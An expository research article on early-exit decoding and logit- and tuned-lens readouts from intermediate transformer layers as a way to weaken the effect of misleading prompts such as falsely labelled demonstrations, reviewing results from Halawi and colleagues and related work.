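# Early-exit decoding from intermediate layers as a way to reduce the influence of misleading context in language models

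## Layers, prompts and the idea of stopping early

Early-exit decoding takes a language model's output from an intermediate layer and does not run the layers after it. Normally, a model passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and produces output only after the last one. Engineers first used early exit to save computing time, and its use against misleading prompts is more recent. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models worked examples with false labels and found that answers taken from a middle layer were right more often than the final ones. It is less clear whether the same holds when the misleading content is a user's mistaken opinion or an inaccurate document.

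### From prompt to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a longer text, it appends one token and runs again. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the computation of a transformer, the design behind these models, into three phases: an embedding turns each token into a vector, a stack of blocks transforms the vectors, and an "unembedding" turns the final vector into probabilities over the vocabulary. A layer here means one of those blocks.

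A film-review task from Halawi and colleagues serves as a running example. The prompt contains the review "Well-rounded tribute", then "Answer: Positive", then a second review, "Saw how bad this movie was", and ends with "Answer:". The model has to supply the next word, which should be "Negative". Researchers call the solved examples demonstrations, and a prompt may hold dozens of them. If the demonstrations' labels are swapped, so that positive reviews are labeled "Negative" and negative reviews are labeled "Positive", a model that continues the pattern will answer "Positive" for the final review.

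Inside the model, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as just the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. (GPT-3, the large model they mention for comparison, has 96 layers.) If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, then

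$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ from its feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP.

The MLP updates the vector at each position using only that vector. Each layer also has several attention heads, which carry information between positions. At the final "Answer:", a head computes a weight for every position up to and including the current one, multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. The model has no other way to read the prompt. Elhage and colleagues show that a model without attention can predict the next token only from the current one. In the film example, such a model would predict from only the last token of "Answer:", so the reviews and their labels could not affect the result. Any influence the swapped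 labels have on the answer must therefore pass through an attention head, even if MLPs then amplify it.

A head in layer 20 takes as input the vectors that layer 19 outputs at every position. When it attends to the label "Negative" after the review "Well-rounded tribute", it receives a vector that nineteen layers have already added to. That vector may by then carry information about the review, perhaps including the fact that the label does not fit. Heads in layer 3 work on vectors that only two layers have added to, which is one reason to expect false labels to have different effects at different depths.

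At the end, the model normalises the last position's vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if we ignore the normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into contributions from every attention head, every MLP and the original embedding. For the film review, the answer depends on the gap between the logits for "Negative" and "Positive", which each component widens or narrows. The same matrix can also be applied to the vector from an earlier layer, such as layer 16, to get a prediction. This technique is known as the logit lens.

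### Three kinds of misleading content

A language model's answer draws on parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights, and on context, which the prompt supplies. Knowing what "bad" means in a film review is an example of parametric knowledge. Usually the two agree, or the context fills in something the weights lack. Context is misleading when it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Researchers usually measure the damage by comparison with the zero-shot answer, which the model gives to the question alone, with no demonstrations or added material.

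Wrongly labelled demonstrations are the most studied case. Halawi and colleagues mostly used permuted labels, where every class consistently gets the label of another class, as in the two-class swap in the film example. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a busy nurse marks a non-urgent case as urgent in a demonstration meant to show a model how to handle patient notes. Real errors of that sort are probably less consistent than a permutation. But permuted labels let an experimenter distinguish copying from confusion, at least with three or more classes, because a model that copies will choose the permuted label, while a confused one will spread its errors across the wrong labels.

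A user's mistaken opinion puts one wrong answer in the prompt, rather than a pattern of inputs and labels for the model to continue. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and add that they think it is Sydney. If the model answers "Canberra" without the opinion but "Sydney" with it, researchers call the behaviour sycophancy.

Many systems also put retrieved or uploaded text in front of the question, and that text may be false, outdated or irrelevant. Wynn and colleagues imagine a physician who uploads notes containing errors and asks for a treatment recommendation. Their experiment used SQuAD v2.0, a question-answering dataset, with some passages that contain the answer and others chosen to mislead the model.

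In all these experiments, the researchers know the right answer and deliberately make the context wrong. A deployed system has no such information. A document that contradicts what the model learned in training may be newer and more accurate, and a user who disagrees with the model is sometimes right. Even the swapped labels could be read as an instruction to exchange the meanings of the two words, though the experiments score the ordinary meanings as correct. Liang and colleagues accordingly list parametric knowledge and faithfulness to the context as separate things that a measure of a model's certainty might track. A method that reduces the influence of all context will make answers worse when the context is good.

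The case for looking inside the model rests on a conjecture by Halawi and colleagues. Models often do well zero-shot, so a model given a harmful prompt may still reach an internal state that favours the right answer before a later part of the computation overrides it.

### Early exit before language models

The idea of leaving a network early came from image recognition, and its purpose was speed. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, first presented at a conference in 2016, start from the rising cost of depth: one widely used network took about twenty times the running time and power of its predecessor to bring the error rate from 11% down to 7%. Plenty of images do not need the extra layers. So they attached small side classifiers at intermediate points and trained them jointly with the main network. (Panda and colleagues had already put a linear classifier after each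 convolutional layer, though without the joint training.)

At each side branch, the network computes class probabilities $p_c$ and their entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. If the entropy is below a threshold set for that exit, the network returns its answer there. Otherwise, the image goes on to the next exit. On three standard networks, 94%, 65% and 41% of test images exited at the first branch, and the networks ran 5.4, 1.5 and 1.9 times as fast on a CPU. Accuracy barely changed on the first network, rose slightly on the second and fell by about 1.5 percentage points on the third. *DistrEE* (2025) builds on the same entropy rule for small devices.

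BranchyNet treats the final layer's answer as the standard and the early answer as a substitute that takes less computation. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) asked whether the early answer might be better. They attached six internal classifiers to image networks, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. In one version, they froze the original weights and trained only the classifiers, which left the network's final predictions unchanged. They said that a network "overthinks" an input when an internal classifier already has the right answer. The effect is wasteful if the final answer is also right, and destructive if the final answer is wrong.

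Waste was common, and confidence-based exits cut average computation by more than half on two of the three datasets while keeping the accuracy. The destructive cases were surprising, since an earlier classifier had been correct in up to about half of a network's errors. VGG-16, a network sorting small photographs into 200 classes, got 59% right at the final layer, but at least one of its classifiers, including the final one, was right on 75% of the images.

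The 75% figure is an upper bound. It counts an image as correct if any of the network's seven predictions is right, but picking the right one requires already knowing the answer. Kaya and colleagues also tested a rule that could run in practice, which stops as soon as a classifier's top probability passes a threshold. With this rule, the best accuracy on the same frozen network was only 60.4%, against 58.6% without early exit. They found that when a correct internal answer later turned into a wrong one, the internal classifier had given the correct answer an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the inputs that most needed an early exit were the least likely to trigger one.

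One of their experiments is closer to the case of misleading context. They took a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training that made the network answer "dog" whenever an image had a small white square in the corner. Accuracy was 92% on clean images and 12% on images with the square. On the marked images, the fourth internal classifier was still 87% accurate, the fifth 76% and the sixth 38%. Early exit at a confidence threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy on these images from 12% to 84%. The square changed the network's answers almost entirely in the last part of the network, and stopping before that part avoided most of the errors. These were small image classifiers with no prompt and no attention heads, and an attacker had trained the bad behaviour in, so the result is only a precedent for the idea.

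In work on false context, "overthinking" still has its destructive sense, meaning that an intermediate layer gives a better answer than the final one. Both "overthinking" and "early exit" have different meanings in research on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. There, overthinking means writing more than the problem needs, and early exit means cutting the written chain short, for instance by inserting an end-of-thinking marker, as in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026). That kind of early exit shortens the text but doesn't change the number of layers used to produce each word, so evidence about one kind is of little use in judging the other.

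### What the hypothesis requires

Applied to misleading prompts, the hypothesis is that false content takes effect mainly in late layers, so that skipping those layers weakens it. The residual stream makes it possible to say this more exactly. Let $g_\ell$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the false one, computed from the vector after layer $\ell$. Leaving aside the final normalisation, which mostly rescales the vector, a model with $L$ layers ends up with

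$$g_L = g_m + \sum_{\ell=m+1}^{L} \delta_\ell$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the amount by which layer $\ell$ shifts the gap. Exit after layer $m$ returns an answer based on $g_m$ and drops the sum. With invented numbers: if the gap for the bad-movie review is +2 after layer 16 and the later layers together contribute −3, the full model ends at −1 and answers "Positive", while an exit at layer 16 gives "Negative".

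Early exit works only if the first $m$ layers are enough to recognise a hostile review and most of the effect of the swapped labels comes after them. The first condition can fail on a hard question, which may need nearly all the layers before the model favours the right answer. The second fails when false content acts from the first few layers, which leaves no good place to stop. The late layers also help on honest prompts, where their $\delta_\ell$ are positive on balance, so exiting at layer 16 loses that benefit. Wynn and colleagues build their method around this difficulty, because the system has to choose where to exit without being told whether the context is helpful or harmful.

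Early exit also doesn't remove the misleading content from the computation. By layer 16, the attention heads in sixteen layers could read the swapped labels, and whatever they copied into the residual stream at the last position is still there. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they report hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. An early exit would also skip any such deletions in later layers. It does prevent later heads from reading more fully processed versions of the same labels.

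An alternative to exiting early is to delete the demonstrations and ask the question alone. This removes the false labels, but also anything useful in the prompt, such as the fact that the answer should be one of two particular words. Wynn and colleagues combine the two methods. Their system accepts an intermediate answer if some layer is confident enough, and otherwise discards the context and returns the zero-shot answer.

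## Reading an answer from a middle layer

In the film-review task, the layer-16 readout applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ to the layer's output vector at the final "Answer:". The layer's answer is whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" scores higher. The model already computes this vector, so the readout adds one matrix multiplication and requires no training.

### The logit lens

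A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, its predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. As a formula:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. The full model does the same calculation, except that it first adds what the later layers contribute:

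$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that setting the whole sum in the second formula to zero gives the first. So the lens at layer 16 gives exactly the answer the model would give if layers 17 onwards added nothing at the last position. What those layers do at earlier positions, which hold the reviews and their labels, does not matter, because earlier positions can affect the last one only through attention heads, and the outputs of the later heads are among the terms set to zero. For a one-word answer, applying the logit lens at layer 16, zeroing the later layers and exiting after layer 16 are therefore the same calculation.

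Replacing the missing layers' contribution with zero is somewhat arbitrary, though. Suppose the late layers add roughly the same vector to every input. The output matrix was trained with that vector present, so leaving it out biases the scores towards some words and away from others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability of each vocabulary item over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ agree. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other.

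The other difficulty is that different layers can represent the same thing differently. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the residual stream drift with depth, often with a sharp change at the last layer, and that a few very large entries can dominate the vector in some layers and be absent from others. The output matrix fits only the last layer's format. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. A wrong answer from such a layer is therefore a poor indication of the evidence the model has gathered by that point.

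### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to translate each layer's vector into the last layer's format before decoding it. They train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for every layer and leave the model itself untouched:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The constant stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix corrects for the change of format. Training chooses both to minimise the KL divergence between the final layer's distribution and the lens's distribution, averaged over ordinary text:

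$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}\big)\big]$$

The training takes 250 steps, and a full set of lenses for one model takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model that other developers made by training LLaMA-13B further.

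The lens is trained to match the final layer's output, whether or not that output is correct. Belrose and colleagues prefer this target to true labels because a map trained on true labels can learn to solve the task itself, using information that plays no part in the model's own answer. But a map trained on the final output learns to predict that output, which can mislead anyone using the lens to study false context. Suppose the stream after layer 12 encodes that the demonstrations pair hostile reviews with "Positive", and later layers usually copy that label into the answer. The best guess at the final answer is then already "Positive", although no layer has yet raised that word's logit. With enough such examples in its training text, the lens would output "Positive" at layer 12, and an observer would conclude that the answer changed earlier than it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside*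 (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns more generally that the learned maps may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output.

It is hard to say how much this happens with false demonstrations. The effect may be small, because ordinary documents contain few such prompts and each layer's single matrix has to serve every kind of input. If anything, it should make a middle layer look more like the final one and so understate the benefit of stopping early. Belrose and colleagues still found that intermediate layers outperformed the final layer under false labels in three models whose early layers the logit lens cannot decode.

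A more recent method takes its matrix from the model's own later layers instead of fitting one to their output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which uses

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ measures how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final-layer stream at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. One multiplies the intermediate vector by $J_\ell$ and decodes as usual. Because the average includes later positions, the top words are ones the model is disposed to use at some point, not necessarily as the next token. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the middle layers yielded "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor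 the output. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings were mostly noise.

### Correcting for a favourite label

Even a good readout can be biased towards one of the label words, regardless of the question. Halawi and colleagues show this with 30 random items from MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing. The model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" whether or not the sentences matched. The bias can also differ between layers and prompt wordings, so raw accuracy partly reflects the bias.

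They therefore report calibrated accuracy. With two classes, an item counts as correct if the right label's probability is above the median probability of that label over the whole dataset. Say that the median probability of "Positive" is 0.70. A review at 0.65 then counts as "Negative", even though the layer gives "Positive" nearly twice the probability of its rival. Four invented reviews show what the correction can recover:

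| Review | Probability of "Positive" | Uncorrected answer | Calibrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.79 | Positive | Positive |
| Favourable | 0.75 | Positive | Positive |
| Hostile | 0.65 | Positive | Negative |
| Hostile | 0.61 | Positive | Negative |

The layer ranks every favourable review above every hostile one, and calibrated accuracy is 100%, although the uncorrected answers are right only half the time, about the same as guessing.

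A layer that favours one label regardless of the input can also appear to know the answer. For example, an early layer might give "Positive" a probability of about 0.70 on every review, with a little random variation. If 80% of the reviews in a sample are favourable, its uncorrected accuracy would be about 80%. It would also look resistant to false demonstrations, because it would keep answering "Positive" to favourable reviews whatever the labels in the prompt are. After calibration on a balanced dataset, about half the reviews of each class would fall above the median and half below, so accuracy would drop to about 50%.

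For $k$ classes, the threshold changes from the median to the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile. With three classes, the right label's probability must be in the top third of its own values over the dataset, since a third of the items in a balanced dataset carry that label. Each label has its own threshold, so two labels can exceed theirs on the same item. The measure is useful for comparing layers, but it doesn't always give a single answer that a system could output.

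Calibration also requires a whole balanced dataset, which a system answering a single question doesn't have. An exit that returns the more probable label may therefore do worse than the calibrated figure for its layer. When Halawi and colleagues repeated their measurements without calibration on GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters), accuracy at early layers became much noisier and on some datasets fell to the level of guessing. On most datasets, an intermediate layer was still more accurate than the final one under false labels. So calibration didn't create the effect, but it makes early layers look more usable than they are without it.

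### Probes and lenses

Researchers can also look for an answer in a middle layer by training a classifier, called a probe, on that layer's vectors, with the true labels as targets. For the film reviews, training a linear probe means searching for a direction $v$ and a constant $c$ such that $v^\top h_\ell + c$ is positive for hostile reviews and negative for favourable ones.

The logit lens has no such freedom. If $w_-$ and $w_+$ are the rows of the output matrix for "Negative" and "Positive", its choice depends only on the sign of

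$$(w_- - w_+)^\top\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens compares two answers along a single fixed direction. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the normalised vector can vary in the other 4,095 without changing the comparison. A layer may have encoded a review's hostility along one of those. Later layers can use this information to raise the score for "Negative", but the lens does not detect it until they do. The tuned lens uses a different direction suited to each layer, but still only one for this comparison.

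Probes tend to find answers at earlier layers than the model's own output stage does. In *SimLens*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that a linear probe recovered the answers to ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, much earlier in the model than the logit lens did. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports a similar gap in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data and is not a language model. On simple linear relationships, a probe could extract the answer at layer 5, while the model's output stage could read it only at layer 8.

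Finding an answer with a probe is limited evidence that the model has computed it. Halawi and colleagues call it a low bar, especially when the task is easy and the vectors have many dimensions, because the probe may compute part of the answer itself. For example, a probe trained on enough labelled reviews can learn to detect traces of words like "bad" in a hostile review, whether or not the model ever combines them into a judgement. If the logit lens gives the right answer, the information lies along a direction that the model itself uses to produce output. A suitable probe could also find that information, but the logit lens may miss information that a probe can find.

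Whether either result shows that the model "knows" the right answer, as Halawi and colleagues conjecture, depends partly on what "knows" means. A probe can support the claim that the right answer is recoverable from the model's state, while a lens can support the stronger claim that the model would give that answer if the later layers added nothing. Neither establishes that the later layers use the information, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, cautions that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on its internal state. Belrose and colleagues erased the directions that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and let the rest of the model run. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the final output (rank correlation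 0.89). This is good evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses in general, but it doesn't establish what the model "knew" about any one review.

The lens can also miss the effects of false content. If it gives the same answers at layer 10 under true and false demonstrations, the false labels may have had no effect yet, or they may already have changed the residual stream in directions the output matrix does not read. Later layers could use that change without attending to the labels again. Similar lens accuracy in early layers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the false content has not affected those layers. Ruling out such an effect would require a probe for whether the demonstrations' labels are true or false, or an intervention on the stream.

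### Single-word answers from two tokens

A readout can be good enough to compare two label words and still be useless for generating text. The calibrated measure uses only the labels' scores, whereas a system that writes text normally chooses from the entire vocabulary. When Ma and colleagues decoded layer 16 of LLaMA-7B directly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and took the highest-scoring token, accuracy was 0.0%. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would have got about half the answers right, so the layer's top token was evidently neither word.

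Ma and colleagues' own method, SimLens, discards every position at a chosen layer except the start token, which opens every prompt, and the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The states of those two positions then pass through the remaining layers as usual. At layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, accuracy on BoolQ rose from 0.0% to 84.9%. Over two models and three datasets, with the best layer for SimLens chosen in each case, it averaged 68.4%, compared with 25.2% for direct decoding at the same layers. The later layers evidently do some conversion that direct decoding leaves out. A tuned lens that Ma and colleagues trained on ARC did nearly as well as SimLens on ARC, but its best accuracy on BoolQ was only 52.6%, so a learned map may need training text that resembles the task.

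SimLens's advantage over the logit lens, with each at its best layer, nearly disappeared on newer models. When both only had to choose among the candidate answers, SimLens scored between 1.1 points below and 0.7 points above the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. It usually reached that level several layers earlier. In one of these tests, both methods scored well above the final layer. Llama-3.1-8B got 63.0% on BoolQ at full depth, 71.9% with the logit lens at layer 29 and 72.1% with SimLens at layer 18. The tests used ordinary questions without planted errors. Ma and colleagues had also fine-tuned all the models on the tasks, so the results may not hold for the models as released.

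SimLens would be interesting to try against false demonstrations because, above the cut, it stops heads from attending to the labels in the prompt but still runs the MLPs, which can finish converting the answer into words. An ordinary exit removes both the attention and the MLPs. Ma and colleagues designed SimLens for speed and for reading intermediate states, and did not test it on misleading prompts. It is also limited to decisions that take a single token, such as a letter or "yes".

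### Longer text and the missing cache

When a model writes a sentence, each new token attends to all the previous ones. At every layer, an attention head turns each position's vector into a key, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The model stores these in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

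Early exit leaves missing entries in the key-value cache. Suppose a 32-layer model stops after layer 16 at one position because the next word is obvious. Layers 17 to 32 then store no keys or values for that position. If the following word is harder and needs layer 20, the attention heads in that layer have no entry to read for the earlier position. The experiments with false demonstrations avoid this problem because they generate only one label. A system could also avoid it by stopping at layer 16 for every token, but it would then be a 16-layer model even for words that need more layers.

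Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDecode*, fill the holes afterwards. They add a small trained output head at three intermediate layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each head is a learned matrix followed by the model's own output matrix, much like a tuned lens, and training likewise minimises the divergence from the final layer. When a head gives a token enough probability, the system emits it and starts on the next one. The skipped layers run later, in parallel with the layers for subsequent tokens, and complete the cache. The final layer's output then becomes available, and the system checks the early token against it. If $p_\ell$ is the early distribution and $p_{\text{final}}$ the final one, it accepts a token $t$ with probability

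$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{final}}(t)}{p_\ell(t)}\right)$$

and otherwise draws a replacement and resumes from there.

On a programming benchmark, this made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1.51 times as fast as normal decoding, with nearly identical output (a consistency of 0.996 by string comparison). Without the check, decoding was 1.64 times as fast as normal, but consistency fell to 0.652. Replacing the trained heads at the intermediate layers with the model's original output head made decoding slower than normal, at 0.84 times the speed, because the readouts rarely reached the confidence needed to trigger an exit. The trained heads worked best on the kind of task used to train them, and training them on a mixture of tasks reduced the speedup to 1.29 times.

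AdaDecode shows that middle layers can help produce good text, but its check against the final layer undermines early exit as a defense against misleading context. If the final layer copies a false label, the check will tend to replace a correct early answer with the copied one. Dropping the check would keep the early answer but lose the consistency that makes the longer text reliable. The deferred layers also attend to the false labels while filling the cache, so later tokens may pick up that influence in the deeper layers.

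*LayerSkip* (2024) retrains all of the model's weights (eight billion in the Llama 3 version). During training it skips layers at random (layer dropout) and teaches intermediate layers to predict the output, so that the model relies less on its deepest layers. At run time the early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers verify them, a method called self-speculative decoding. The full-depth model therefore again determines the final output, but because of the retraining, that output can differ from the original model's.

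### How much newer models allow

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked how many layers a model can skip without such retraining. They tested open models from several families on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, with 100 prompts from each of four datasets. For each layer $\ell$ they computed the share of layers an exit would skip, $w_\ell = (L-\ell)/L$, and the cosine similarity between that layer's output and the final one, rescaled to a value $\tilde S_\ell$ between 0 and 1. The early-exit adaptability score (EAS) is the average over layers of

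$$A_\ell = \tilde S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\, w_\ell^{\,1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between fidelity and speed.

They also ran an oracle test, in which the program is given the final layer's logits in advance and exits at the first layer whose logits are similar enough to them. For each model, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than about five points. The table gives the share of layers skipped on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

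| Model | EAS | Skipped on MMLU | Skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

On MMLU, even the older Llama2-7B could skip only about one and a half of its 32 layers per token, and Llama3-8B could skip almost none. These estimates are generous because the oracle runs every layer for each token before choosing an exit, so its cache never has missing entries.

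The study reports a decline across generations, which is clearest in the Llama family. Qwen models' adaptability scores rose instead, from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3. The score also doesn't track the oracle closely. Qwen3-8B and Llama2-7B have nearly the same score, but on MMLU Llama2-7B skipped over forty times as many layers. Wei, Du and colleagues also conclude that standard dense models suit early exit better than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. But they compared only one model of each kind, and GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, has the highest score of all.

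The oracle test counts an exit as good when the intermediate output resembles the final one, but the reason to stop early under false labels is that the final output is wrong. A model that could skip almost no layers in this test could still have a middle layer that resists false demonstrations. Low similarity is still a warning for anyone who relies on the logit lens, because the answer may not yet be in a form the output matrix can decode. In Qwen2-7B, the similarity of the logits was low or even negative through most of the network. Training seems to reduce the similarity between intermediate and final layers. Late in the training of Pythia-12B, a stretch of middle layers emerged with little similarity to the final one, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B aligned with its final output at a later layer than the base version did. Chat products generally run on instruction-tuned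 models, so direct readouts may work less well there than on the base models that many of these experiments used.

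## What happens layer by layer when the examples are wrongly labelled

The swapped film reviews come from one of fourteen text-classification datasets in *Overthinking the Truth*, presented by Halawi and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The others cover hate speech, paraphrases, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. In a fifteenth, a toy task, the model sorts words such as "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. The eleven models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters. Eight were only pretrained, including GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and four Pythia models, and three were instruction-tuned versions.

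For each model and dataset, Halawi and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations (20 for GPT2-XL, which can read less text at once). They drew new demonstrations and a new permutation of the labels for every prompt. They also tried two milder kinds of false prompt, one with random labels and one in which half the demonstrations had correct labels and half had permuted ones.

At the final layer, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy was 28 points lower with 40 permuted demonstrations than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half-correct labels. On the tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often with 40 false demonstrations as with none, so it was partly copying the pattern rather than just making random errors.

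### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues then decoded every layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels. The two curves then separated within a few layers, as accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones.

The split is placed at the critical layer, the first layer where the accuracy gap between correct and false labels reaches half its final size. If a model ends at 70% accuracy with correct labels and 40% with false ones, the critical layer is the first where the gap reaches 15 points. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B, and between layers 10 and 13 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX.

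Even in tasks as different as hate-speech detection and topic classification, accuracy with correctly labelled examples and accuracy with wrongly labelled ones diverge at nearly the same depth. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model encodes whether a demonstration is correct only around this depth, so attention heads that depend on that information can't act any earlier. Consistent with this, switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely.

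Stopping soon after the split usually worked better than running the whole model. GPT-J did better at layer 16 than at its final layer on all but one dataset, and Llama-2-7B did better at layer 19 on all fourteen. Llama-2-7B had much more training text for its size than the older models, so undertraining is unlikely to explain its result. Mixing true and false demonstrations in proportions from 20% to 80% produced curves that moved smoothly between the all-true and all-false extremes.

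Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a stronger version of the pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B. The task was to label short descriptions "dog" or "cat". When the right answer was "dog", all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat". The logit lens scored about 100% at layers 9 to 11 and 0% by layer 14. With balanced, correct demonstrations, it also scored about 100% in those middle layers but fell to 49% by the final layer.

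The 100% figure doesn't establish that the middle layers were distinguishing dogs from cats. Liu scored only the items whose answer was "dog", and a layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also get 100% on them. Using the same lens in both conditions makes the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't rule out this possibility.

### How much accuracy comes back

Beating the final layer on most datasets is compatible with a small average gain. Halawi and colleagues give averages over the fourteen datasets for three models, with the later layers either running or set to zero:

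| Model and last layer kept | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, early exit | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, early exit | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 42% |
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 26% |
| GPT-NeoX, layer 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% | 2% |

The last column compares the gap between correct and permuted labels before and after the exit. If $C$ is accuracy with correct labels and $P$ accuracy with permuted ones, the share closed by an exit at layer $m$ is

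$$1 - \frac{C_m - P_m}{C_L - P_L}$$

Early exit shrinks GPT-J's gap between correct and permuted labels by 42%, from 28.1 points to 16.3. But 1.5 points of that reduction come from worse performance on correct prompts, which is not an improvement. If we count only the gain under permuted labels, early exit recovers 37% of the loss in GPT-J, 22% in GPT2-XL and 5% in GPT-NeoX.

Random guessing would score about 37% on average across the datasets, six of which have two classes and the rest between three and fourteen. With permuted labels, the full GPT-J model is no better than guessing on average. Layer 16 is about 11 points better than guessing, so it holds useful information that the final answer loses, but it is still much worse than the full model with correct labels, which is 29 points better than guessing.

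Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points. GPT-J's gain of 10.3 points is about five times that, GPT2-XL's 2.7 points is only slightly larger, and GPT-NeoX's 0.9 points is less than half of it. These standard errors may be too large, since 1.5 points is roughly what 1,000 prompts on a single dataset would give, and an average over fourteen datasets should vary less. Dividing the errors by $\sqrt{14}$ would make the GPT2-XL gain convincing but leave GPT-NeoX's in doubt.

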